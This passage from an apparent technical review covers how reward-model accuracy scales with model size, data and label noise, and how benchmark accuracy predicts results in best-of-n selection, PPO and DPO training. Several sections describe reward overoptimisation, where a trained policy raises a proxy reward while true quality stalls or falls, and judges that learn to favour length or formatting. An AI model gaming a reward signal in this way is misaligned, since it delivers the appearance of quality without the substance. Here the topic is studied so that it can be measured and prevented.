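$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

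where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training comparisons, and the other letters are constants to fit. The floor $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that a large enough model could predict every verdict of judges who contradict one another.

Before using the curve, the developer should fit it without the largest model and measure the error when it forecasts that model's loss. The developer should then report this error alongside any later forecast.

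In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained four reward models on the same comparisons, each four times as large as the last, and is deciding whether to train one with 128 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.637 | 64.0 |
| 2 billion | 0.607 | 68.4 |
| 8 billion | 0.589 | 71.0 |
| 32 billion (held out) | 0.580 | 72.3 |

Among the three smaller models, the first fourfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.030 and the second by 0.018, which is 0.6 times as much. Under a power law with a floor, the gains keep shrinking by the same factor. The next gain is therefore 0.011, which gives a forecast of 0.578 for the 32-billion-parameter model. All the gains still to come add up to $0.018 \times 0.6/(1-0.6) = 0.027$, so the floor is $0.589 - 0.027 = 0.562$. With $N$ in billions, the fitted law is

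$$L = 0.562 + 0.058\,N^{-0.37}$$

The data term doesn't appear because every model saw the same data, which makes that term a constant and part of the floor.

The forecast is 0.002 below the measured loss of 0.580. This error is better judged against the improvement in loss than against the loss itself. The developer expected an improvement of 0.011 and got 0.009, so the forecast overestimated the improvement by about a fifth. A power law without a floor, fitted to the same three models, predicts a loss of 0.565. Its error of 0.015 is larger than the 0.009 error from assuming no improvement.

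Accuracy on the ladder rises by about 1.5 points for each 0.01 drop in loss, so the loss forecast implies an accuracy of 72.6%, compared with the measured 72.3%. Refitting the curve to all four models gives a predicted loss of about 0.574 at 128 billion parameters. At that size, the developer would gain less than one point of accuracy and pay four times as much for each score.

The result for the next model size is much easier to forecast than the floor. If the 2-billion-parameter model had come out at 0.609 instead of 0.607, the forecast for 32 billion would have moved only from 0.578 to 0.575, but the estimated floor would have dropped from 0.562 to 0.539. Random variation between training runs can easily produce a difference of 0.002. Repeating some of the runs and refitting the curve gives a range for the forecast, which widens quickly for sizes further beyond the last measured model.

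### How label noise caps accuracy

Part of the floor comes from the labels. Suppose 25% of the labels in a test set contradict the true order of the answers, because judges misread something or clicked carelessly. A perfect scorer puts every pair in the true order, agrees with the correct 75% of the labels and disagrees with the rest. Its measured accuracy is 75%. The lowest loss it can reach comes from predicting each pair with 75% confidence:

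$$-0.75\log 0.75 - 0.25\log 0.25 = 0.562$$

This equals the floor in the invented example, so labels this noisy would account for the whole floor. The power law without a floor predicts 0.543 at 128 billion parameters, which no scorer could reach on those labels.

Noise also compresses the differences between models. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a scorer that orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of

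$$m = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a measured accuracy of 71.0% corresponds to a true accuracy of 92%, and 72.3% to nearly 95%. Each percentage point gained in measured accuracy is therefore a gain of two points in true accuracy. A developer who sees only the measured figures might stop while worthwhile gains remain, or give up on a model that is already close to perfect.

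The formula assumes the errors are random. If judges consistently favour longer answers, a model can learn to do the same. Its measured accuracy can then exceed the formula's ceiling while its true accuracy falls.

The usual way to estimate label noise is to have two people label the same pairs independently. If each errs at rate $\varepsilon$, they agree on a share $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$ of the pairs, which is 62.5% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. This is lower than the accuracy ceiling of $1-\varepsilon$, or 75%, because either person's errors can cause a disagreement, whereas a perfect scorer loses accuracy only through errors in the label.

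Better labelling can raise the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach, but it leaves less data to train on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time when the researcher was strongly confident in the preference.

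If both sides erred equally often and independently, those rates would correspond to noise of 38% and 20%, and to accuracy ceilings of 62% and 80%. The second ceiling is probably higher than that, because the confidence filter applied to only one side. But the filter also cut the number of comparisons from 370 to 65. A developer who filters training data this strictly has to buy several times as many labels to end up with the same amount of data.

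### Early trends

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained reward models to judge summaries and found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size and of data. These trends are useful for short extrapolations, but the gains must eventually shrink, because a fixed gain per doubling would push accuracy above 100%.

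Askell and colleagues (2021), also at Anthropic, trained a reward model on votes from internet forums before training it on human preference data. According to Wang and colleagues, the WorldPM team, this first stage helped the model learn more from small sets of human labels, and the benefits carried over to different datasets. But the human data included only about 5,000 comparisons, the test data came from the same source as the training data, and Askell and colleagues did not measure how the results changed with the amount of forum data.

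### What 15 million forum votes improve

WorldPM tried to measure how a reward model's accuracy depends on its size and training data. For each forum question, Wang and colleagues sampled two answers with different net votes and treated the one with more votes as preferred. They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, the StackExchange model scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, which suggests that much of what it learned about good answers had little to do with mathematics.

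The team then trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets. None of the test sets came from StackExchange, so the curves measure how well the voters' preferences carry over to other tasks. The curves fall into three groups.

In the three adversarial sets, the worse answer reads well but contains a planted factual error, leaves something out or drifts off the subject. The loss on these sets fell as a power law in the amount of training data at every model size. A developer who had trained only the small models could have correctly predicted that the large one would improve.

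The six objective sets cover code, mathematics, knowledge and exact instruction-following, each judged by a checkable result. With more data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder sets such as GPQA's science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six. Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. A larger model may therefore improve with more data even if a small model's loss stays flat or rises, at least on tests the small model can barely do.

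More data brought no improvement on the three subjective sets at any model size. These sets record the preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena, trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset), and GPT-4. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did clearly worse than the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which performed about equally well.

Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Many judges like long, heavily formatted answers, and WorldPM relied less on such features as it grew. Early in training, it was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed level while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. A model that stops relying on length gets better at predicting StackExchange votes but may get worse at predicting the preferences of judges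 who reward length.

To test this, the team predicted each verdict from a weighted sum of the reward model's score difference and the differences in four style features: length, lists, headings and bold text. They fitted the weights to the test labels, which gives every reward model the full benefit of the judges' style preferences, so any remaining differences between the models must come from something else. The adjustment hardly changed the results on the trained annotators' labels, but it substantially changed those on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, with larger changes for larger models. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it did slightly worse.

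The style explanation thus accounts for much of the missing benefit from size, but not for the missing benefit from data, since the adjusted curves still failed to improve with more training. The paper does not explain why. Another result partly supports the style explanation. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose among 256 answers to each prompt, its choices kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs as scored by Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark whose judge is told to value concision. As scored by Alpaca Eval, whose judge has no such instructions and favours length, its choices were best after 0.6 million pairs.

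Accuracy after further training is a more practical measure of how much size helps. The team trained the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models on two sets of preference data: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs, and RLHFlow, with about 800,000. The table gives the style-adjusted accuracy with and without the earlier forum training stage.

| Accuracy (%) | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, forum first, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, forum first, 800,000 pairs |
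|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Flawed but fluent answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 | 83.1 | 89.8 | 83.4 | 87.9 | 87.5 |

With 800,000 pairs, a model ten times as large gains 11 points on knowledge, 2 on users' preferences and almost nothing on mathematics. An average over the four rows would hide these differences, so each type of task needs its own curve. The forum stage helps most when other data is scarce. It raises the 72-billion-parameter model's knowledge score by nearly 5 points when there are 7,000 pairs, but by 0.3 when there are 800,000. The formula with separate terms for size and data can't represent this interaction between data sources. The two datasets also differ in content,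 so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

### A sudden drop in the loss

For most of the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss fell smoothly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, but it dropped abruptly at about 12.6 million pairs. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, spiked at the same moment and soon subsided. A smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the drop, and one fitted to the whole run would fit poorly both before and after it.

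Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and believe the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on the shape of two curves in a single run. Optimisation can be unstable with a batch of 10,000 pairs, and a change in the data at that point in the sequence could also lower the training loss. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help to separate these explanations, but would require training a 72-billion-parameter model again.

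Whichever explanation is right, the held-out error describes how far a curve misses when training proceeds as before, so it can't cover a sudden change that none of the smaller runs went through. After such a change, the safest course is to discard the fit and fit a new curve to only the later points.

### Training signals that need no judges

Human comparisons are much scarcer than text, so two groups have looked for training signals that software can generate without human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) describes POLAR, a model trained to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. POLAR reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and learns to score the candidate higher if it came from the same model as the reference. A second stage of training on human rankings then teaches it which differences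 matter to people. In use, POLAR scores an answer by its similarity to a good reference, which someone has to supply.

The team trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens and fitted two laws for the loss on the authorship task, one in the number of parameters $N$ and one in the training compute $C$:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad\qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

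The exponents are small. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 0.91, and using ten times as much compute multiplies it by 0.92. Both fits look excellent, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of about 0.99.

That figure offers limited reassurance, because neither law has a floor. Some floor must exist, since two different language models will sometimes write the same answer, and it is then impossible to tell from the text which one wrote it. Between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, the first law falls only from 0.424 to 0.373. A curve with a floor at 0.30 that matches it at both ends stays within 0.003 of it in between, which is about the scatter expected with an $R^2$ of 0.99. At 70 billion parameters the two curves give 0.311 and 0.335, and results from five small models aren't enough to choose between them.

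Another limitation of these laws is that they predict loss, while most users need to know preference accuracy. The first law predicts that loss falls by about 6% between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, yet the finished POLAR models of those sizes scored about the same on tests of human preference, though the larger one provided better rewards for reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to forecast preference accuracy therefore has to measure it directly on the ladder.

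Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used an even simpler signal. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and trained a reward model to score each opening's true continuation above those of other passages in the same batch. Training on 11 million tokens, very little text for a language model, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points over the untrained starting point. The gain reached 16.1 points on mathematics, and accuracy on safety questions also improved.

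Accuracy rose steadily with the number of tokens, but the paper fits no scaling law, and the number of tokens would be a poor variable for one because the gain also depends on how the text is batched and cut. In a batch of $B$ passages, each opening has $B-1$ wrong continuations, so larger batches provide more comparisons from the same text. With the same 11 million tokens, the gain was 1.0 point for a batch of 8, 6.7 for 16 and 7.7 for 32. Cutting passages only at the ends of sentences reduced the gain for a batch of 32 from 7.7 to 0.8, apparently because the wrong continuations then came from unrelated passages and were too easy to reject. All these gains are the highest at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

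The method still performs far worse than training on good labels. The experiment's 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.2% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give about 25%. A Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 74.7%. Unlabelled text, like forum votes, may be a cheap first stage of training, but nobody has yet shown how far its gains extend.

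### Data quality and the choice of starting model

The Skywork family also provides real data for trying the fitting procedure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports average accuracy across seven benchmarks for seven models of various sizes, all trained on the same 26 million pairs.

| Starting model | Parameters | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
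| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

A power law with a floor, fitted to the error rates of the three smallest Qwen3 models, forecasts 79.4% accuracy for the largest, very close to the measured 79.3%. The same curve levels off at about 86%, but this ceiling is specific to the Qwen3 models and isn't a limit set by noisy labels in the benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model nearly reached that level with the same data, and reached 88.6% when the team added the pairs it had discarded, with their labels reversed.

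The Llama models are much harder to forecast. A power law through the two smaller ones predicts 80.7% accuracy at 8 billion parameters, which is 5 points too low, and adding a floor would make the error larger. The large model comes from an earlier release than the small ones, so the models differ in how they were made as well as in size, despite their similar names and steady progression of sizes.

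Data quality can outweigh an even larger difference in size. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 75.2% across seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. A forecast from size alone would have put the smaller model far behind on all seven, but it was ahead on five. It was well behind on the other two, scoring 90.3% against 95.1% on RewardBench and 68.3% against 76.5% on RewardBench 2. Those two results are a reason to test the smaller model on the intended tasks before replacing the larger one.

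*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not improve the reward model over one trained on the small starting set, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising accuracy. Filtering by language models alone raised the average by only 0.1 points. Human checking helped more, especially when annotators had more information and better tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average from 71.0% to 71.4%. The average reached 72.1% when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 74.2% when they could also use search engines and other tools. The number of comparisons $D$ in the scaling formula therefore has a stable meaning only if the quality of added comparisons stays the same. Developers often break this condition without noticing, because they use their best data first.

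These results also suggest another explanation for WorldPM's flat curves on subjective tests. With 72 billion parameters and both stages of training, WorldPM predicted the preferences of Chatbot Arena users 68.9% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model reached 77.3% on the same benchmark, and 79.8% with the reversed pairs. The two papers scored the benchmark slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The benchmark's labels can't have limited WorldPM to 69%, since Skywork scored higher on them. StackExchange votes probably contain little information about what Chatbot Arena users like, so adding more votes doesn't help. A plateau on the ladder can mean that the data is unsuitable, and only a trial with different data can distinguish this from a limit in the test.

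The choice of starting language model has a large effect on accuracy, even with the same training data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using the same preference data and tuning the learning rate separately for each. They sorted the models into three groups by size and compared each with the Llama 3 model in its group, the usual choice at the time. The best alternative scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench. These are relative gains, so 14% on a score of 70 is about 10 points. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better than the Llama 3 models.

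Two versions of the same model can differ by just as much. A reward model trained from the raw version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has learned only to continue text, scored 72.9% overall. One trained from Tulu 3, the same model after training on example conversations, scored 84.2%. The later stages that developers use to make a chat model more agreeable or better at reasoning then lowered the score by 3 to 5%. Every model in a ladder has to come from the same stage, or the effects of training will be mistaken for effects of size.

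Testing 40 starting models is expensive, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried to predict reward model accuracy from published benchmark results. Several benchmarks correlated with accuracy at 0.8 or more but were poor at identifying the very best models. A regression selected five of more than 30 candidate variables: two coding tests, a test of toxic language, a test of instruction following, and the number of parameters. Its picks overlapped 18% more with the true top five to ten than those of the best single benchmark. The team fitted the final regression to all 40 models, so it would probably do less well on new ones. It is still a sensible way to shortlist starting models, each of which then needs its own trial run.

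### When a stronger model is no better a judge

General ability doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Baig and colleagues used the researchers' scores to build a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, keeping only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Most of the frontier models tested in August 2026 were indistinguishable from guessing. Scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Claude Opus 5 was near chance despite its high scores on tests of practical work.

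More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model benefited in both of the formats tested. Some errors arose because, when two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, although their instructions warned against this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, on a subset of only 18 pairs.

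Newer models were not clearly better than older ones. Baig and colleagues tested models released between about October 2025 and August 2026, and only Fable 5 scored above chance, by a narrow margin. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% in 19 trials out of 20, so small differences between models could be due to chance. There was no strong upward trend over that period, though one would have been visible even with this few pairs.

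The test may underrate both people and models. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and that the models wrote little and could not search the web. The paper's schedule matches the ten-minute figure, allowing two and a half hours for 15 proposals, including discussion. More time might produce less noisy labels, and perhaps a different ranking of the models.

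All of these models were prompted judges, not trained reward models. Their results are evidence against forecasting a judge's accuracy from its general ability or release date, but they don't show how a reward model trained on researchers' preferences would improve with size. The existing scores are probably too few to settle that, since they cover only 135 proposals, while the smallest dataset in the WorldPM experiments had 7,000 comparisons.

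## Checking whether benchmark accuracy predicts results in use

Accuracy on fixed comparisons is easy to measure, but developers need a reward model to give them better answers, either by selecting from a policy's output or by providing scores to train a policy. A scaling forecast predicts only accuracy, so its value depends on how well accuracy predicts the quality of those answers.

Researchers test this by measuring the accuracy of several reward models on the same set of comparisons. They then use each model for the same task, such as choosing the best of 16 answers or training a copy of the same policy. They measure the quality of the resulting answers with human votes, answer keys or a gold reward, and calculate the correlation between accuracy and quality. Pearson's coefficient is 1 when quality rises exactly linearly with accuracy and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's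 coefficient applies the same calculation to the models' ranks on accuracy and quality.

Training a policy for every reward model is expensive, so many experiments include fewer than ten reward models. With nine, a correlation of 0.77 between benchmark accuracy and policy performance is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation also depends on which models are included. Almost any benchmark can separate useless reward models from good ones, so including useless ones can raise the correlation even if the benchmark is little help in choosing among good ones, which is what a developer usually has to do.

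### Selecting the best of several answers

The link between benchmark accuracy and results in use is strongest in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2.

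The benchmark resembles the task because most of its questions require the reward model to score one correct answer above three wrong ones. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the correlation. The subset on factual accuracy predicted the results best, and the maths subset predicted both maths and coding results well.

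The weak policy also helped. The team tried stronger policies but rejected them because so many of their 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference. A reward model's benchmark score will probably matter less for a developer with a strong policy and easy prompts.

### The same reward models in selection and in training

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings of a gold and a proxy model.

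For each pairing they estimated policy regret, the quality lost by optimising against the proxy instead of the gold model:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward. If $J$ is 1.0 at the start, 3.0 after optimising against the gold model and 2.5 after optimising against the proxy, the ratio is 0.75, so the proxy produced three quarters of the gain achieved with the gold model. A negative ratio means optimising against the proxy made the policy worse.

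Accuracy had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak. The correlations are moderate by ordinary standards, but reward models of similar accuracy often produced quite different results. The test was also favourable to accuracy, because the ten models differed only in how much random noise their labels contained, whereas real reward models also differ in their starting models, data and biases.

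Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, the most predictive pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards answers that are mostly good. Testing accuracy on the same subject as the prompts helped only for best-of-n. Best-of-n results on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on maths and at no more than 0.34 with accuracy on any other subject. Under PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15.

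Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a proxy score were simply the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Their equations then reduce to a direct link between accuracy $a$ on random pairs and the share $s$ of any rise in the proxy reward that is real:

$$s = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

If a proxy's errors were only random noise, a developer could tell from its accuracy alone how much of a rise in proxy reward was real. Half of the rise would be real at 75% accuracy, and about 90% of it at 90% accuracy. The best-of-n results included clear exceptions. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell however hard the team optimised against the proxies. With another, it fell under nearly all of them, even though some had similar accuracy. Random noise alone can't explain a fall, because the gold reward would still rise with the proxy reward.

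Another approach is to choose test pairs by how well they predict overoptimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) recommends pairs that differ in correctness and as little else as possible, several comparisons across a wide range of good and bad answers, and answers from many different models. However, test designs that tracked overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some downstream results, so the paper recommends using overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal. One possible reason for the worse predictions is that a reward model can avoid causing a decline and still teach the policy very little.

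### When the policy and the reward model don't match

Malik and colleagues also trained the Tulu policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy. The last column shows the policy's average score on nine tests after PPO, compared with 54.1 before it.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good models, same lineage and similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
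| Three poor models, same lineage and similar prompts | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two models trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three models from a different lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but they worked poorly for training the policy. Training with the top scorer of all 17 improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while training with the nine good models from the policy's own lineage improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. This happened even though the two lineages are closely related. The three models came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu and differs only in its later training.

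The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result also depends on the range of models included. It is 0.88 across the twelve models in the first two rows, but slightly negative among the nine good ones. Once a matching reward model was good enough, more accuracy brought no measurable benefit.

The team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap, but did not establish its cause. All three mismatched models came from a single starting model, so the size of the effect with other starting models is unknown. The other benchmarks they tried would not have exposed the problem, since scores on them correlated with RewardBench 2 at 0.89 or more. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage.

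In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found a stronger link between benchmark accuracy and training results, using human votes to measure quality. Nine reward models scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The team turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs and trained a copy of Llama on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies, without knowing which was which.

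The team's benchmark, PPE, includes about 16,000 earlier votes from the same website. Accuracy on those votes was the best predictor of the trained policies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings. A reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated policy of the nine, slightly below the untrained one. In the InternLM2 family, the 20-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model on questions with checkable answers, but its policy was rated 31 points lower.

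The 0.77 figure is probably optimistic. It is the best of many combinations of measures and categories, all tested on the same nine models, and votes from one website naturally predict later votes on the same site. The experiment was also closer to selection than to reinforcement learning, because the reward models scored only answers from the untrained policy, not text from a policy that had adapted to them.

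### Scores that are correct but too close together

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy poorly. Suppose a policy writes an excellent, a fair and a poor answer to a prompt, each a third of the time.

| Answer | True quality | Accurate scorer | Less accurate scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | −1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

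A small training step makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. The initial gain in true quality is therefore proportional to the sum, over the three answers, of each answer's true quality times its score minus the average score. For the accurate scorer, this sum is $0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02$. The less accurate scorer ranks the poor answer above the fair one, but its sum is $0.63 + 0 + 0.27 = 0.90$, so the policy initially improves 45 times as fast.

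A KL penalty turns slow learning into a permanent limit, because the policy stops moving away from its starting point once the added penalty would outweigh the gain in score. With a penalty weight of 0.05, training with the accurate scorer would raise the share of excellent answers from 33% to only 40%, while training with the other scorer would raise it to nearly 100%.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount depends on the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. It grows at least as fast as this variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum time tenfold. In best-of-n, where the gaps between scores don't matter, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

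Multiplying the accurate scorer's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the example. But a single multiplier for all prompts doesn't help if the large gaps in the reward model's scores are between answers the policy rarely writes. GRPO helps by rescaling the scores separately for each prompt, but this also enlarges any errors among answers with nearly equal scores.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against five reward models, a gold reward model, and a copy of the gold model that kept its rankings but had smaller gaps between scores. They first put all the scores on a common scale. The five reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own answers. The table includes three of the five.

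| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half on the policy's answers | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None on the policy's answers | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the prompts, score variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward, and accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation arose partly because the experiment deliberately included a perfectly accurate model whose scores varied little. Variance and accuracy combined gave the best prediction, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward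 levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Variance thus affects how fast a policy learns, while accuracy has more influence on how long it can train before the gold reward stalls or falls.

High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the gold reward. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

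A benchmark of other models' answers would have ranked the first three reward models in the table in reverse order of their accuracy on the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. The results probably differ because the two teams made their reward models differently. Random label noise makes a reward model worse on answers from every source, whereas training on answers from one source improves it especially on that source.

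### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model can reach the right verdict through reasoning that would fail in other cases. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone describes freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but the reason it generates is the sympathetic answer's bulleted list. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write more lists.

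Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, coding and general use kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

To look for the cause, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. When RRM-32B reached the correct verdict on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, its reasons didn't match the reference 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar on RewardBench 2 and wider on PPE. The researchers then defined a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Across the three benchmarks, this score had a correlation of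 0.92 to 0.96 with training results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

That contrast is based on seven judges and depends heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. Without it, the paper's figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy is no longer a poor one. Two of the remaining judges were also trained specifically to give matching reasons, and Gemini both wrote most of the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them.

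The training experiments are more persuasive. Rewarding the 8-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy it trained scored 57.6 on average, compared with 58.1 for one trained by the original judge. Rewarding the judge for correct reasons as well gave similar accuracy and a policy that scored 59.7. With 14-billion-parameter judges, rewarding both verdicts and reasons again produced the best policy, which scored 61.7, compared with 59.4 when only verdicts were rewarded.

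### Reasoning judges that lose their lead in training

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The task was writing short stories, which no program can check.

The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gives verdicts without reasoning. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that had more votes treated as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled nearly 22,000 more pairs, which were used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which rewarded them when their reasoning ended in the same verdict as the gold judge's.

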